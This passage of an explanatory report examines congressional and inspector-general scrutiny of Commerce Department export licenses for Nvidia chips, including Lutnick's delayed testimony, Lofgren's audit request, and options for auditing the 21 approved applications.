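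Lutnick was due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10 but backed out. *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the committee set a sworn interview for December 17 after its chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel an appearance. The session will be public, according to *Lutnick Agrees to Public Testimony on Nvidia Chips* (Faisal, 2026). The department promised in a statement that "the American people will get the answers they deserve", which does not answer the allegations.

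### Pending and requested audits

The OIG has announced an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced computing chips. It is the first known OIG review that might cover the new licenses, but its scope is unclear. If it is the project on the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia listed in the OIG's March 2026 work plan, it may not examine sales to China.

House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026) describes a December 2 request by Representative Zoe Lofgren of California that the OIG broaden the evaluation. She asked it to examine whether Lutnick had directed Kessler to intervene in the Megaspeed investigation on Nvidia's behalf, and whether the financial interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm with ties to Lutnick, had influenced the department's decisions. The request does not establish that either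 happened, and the OIG can decline to examine them.

An evaluation limited to possible conflicts of interest would leave most of the licensing process untested. Auditors would investigate a conflict by looking at communications and financial records, but to review licensing they would compare applications, certifications and shipments.

The second task would be unusually manageable because the approvals in the House committee's records covered only 21 applications. Auditors could read every file instead of drawing a sample. They could confirm each buyer's address, compare the reviewing agencies' recommendations with what BIS approved, and check whether BIS had received the required certifications before any chips left the country. A result based on all 21 files would have no sampling error, unlike the OIG's earlier finding from 76 of 17,801 approvals.

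In 2024, GAO promised a report on enforcement of the chip rules. That report could also be relevant because it might cover chips diverted through other countries, but GAO planned it a year before the H200 approvals.

Most lawmakers have asked for records and testimony instead of audits. The Senate Banking Committee announced Warren's July 2026 demand for information. Wyden and Neal asked Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia's licenses, and Mast asked Kessler to appear at a hearing on December 3 (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). Control of Congress changes hands in January 2027, which should give the Democrats making these requests more power to compel answers.

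Records requested by Congress can reveal an instruction or a warning that an ordinary audit might miss. But members usually ask for records about a case that already worries them, so those records are poor evidence of how BIS handles other cases. An audit that followed every approved license from application to delivery would include the cases nobody has complained about.

The Commerce Department OIG's October 2026 list of management challenges may help determine which audits the office starts next, but it states priorities and does not evaluate any license.

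Mollenkamp reports that a proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill would require security mechanisms that help officials verify whether chips have been diverted to countries of concern. The amendment would also ban exports of certain very powerful chips to those countries. If the mechanisms worked, BIS would rely less on announced visits to find out where chips were. But they might not show who was using the chips, so BIS would still need reliable information about the buyer's customers.
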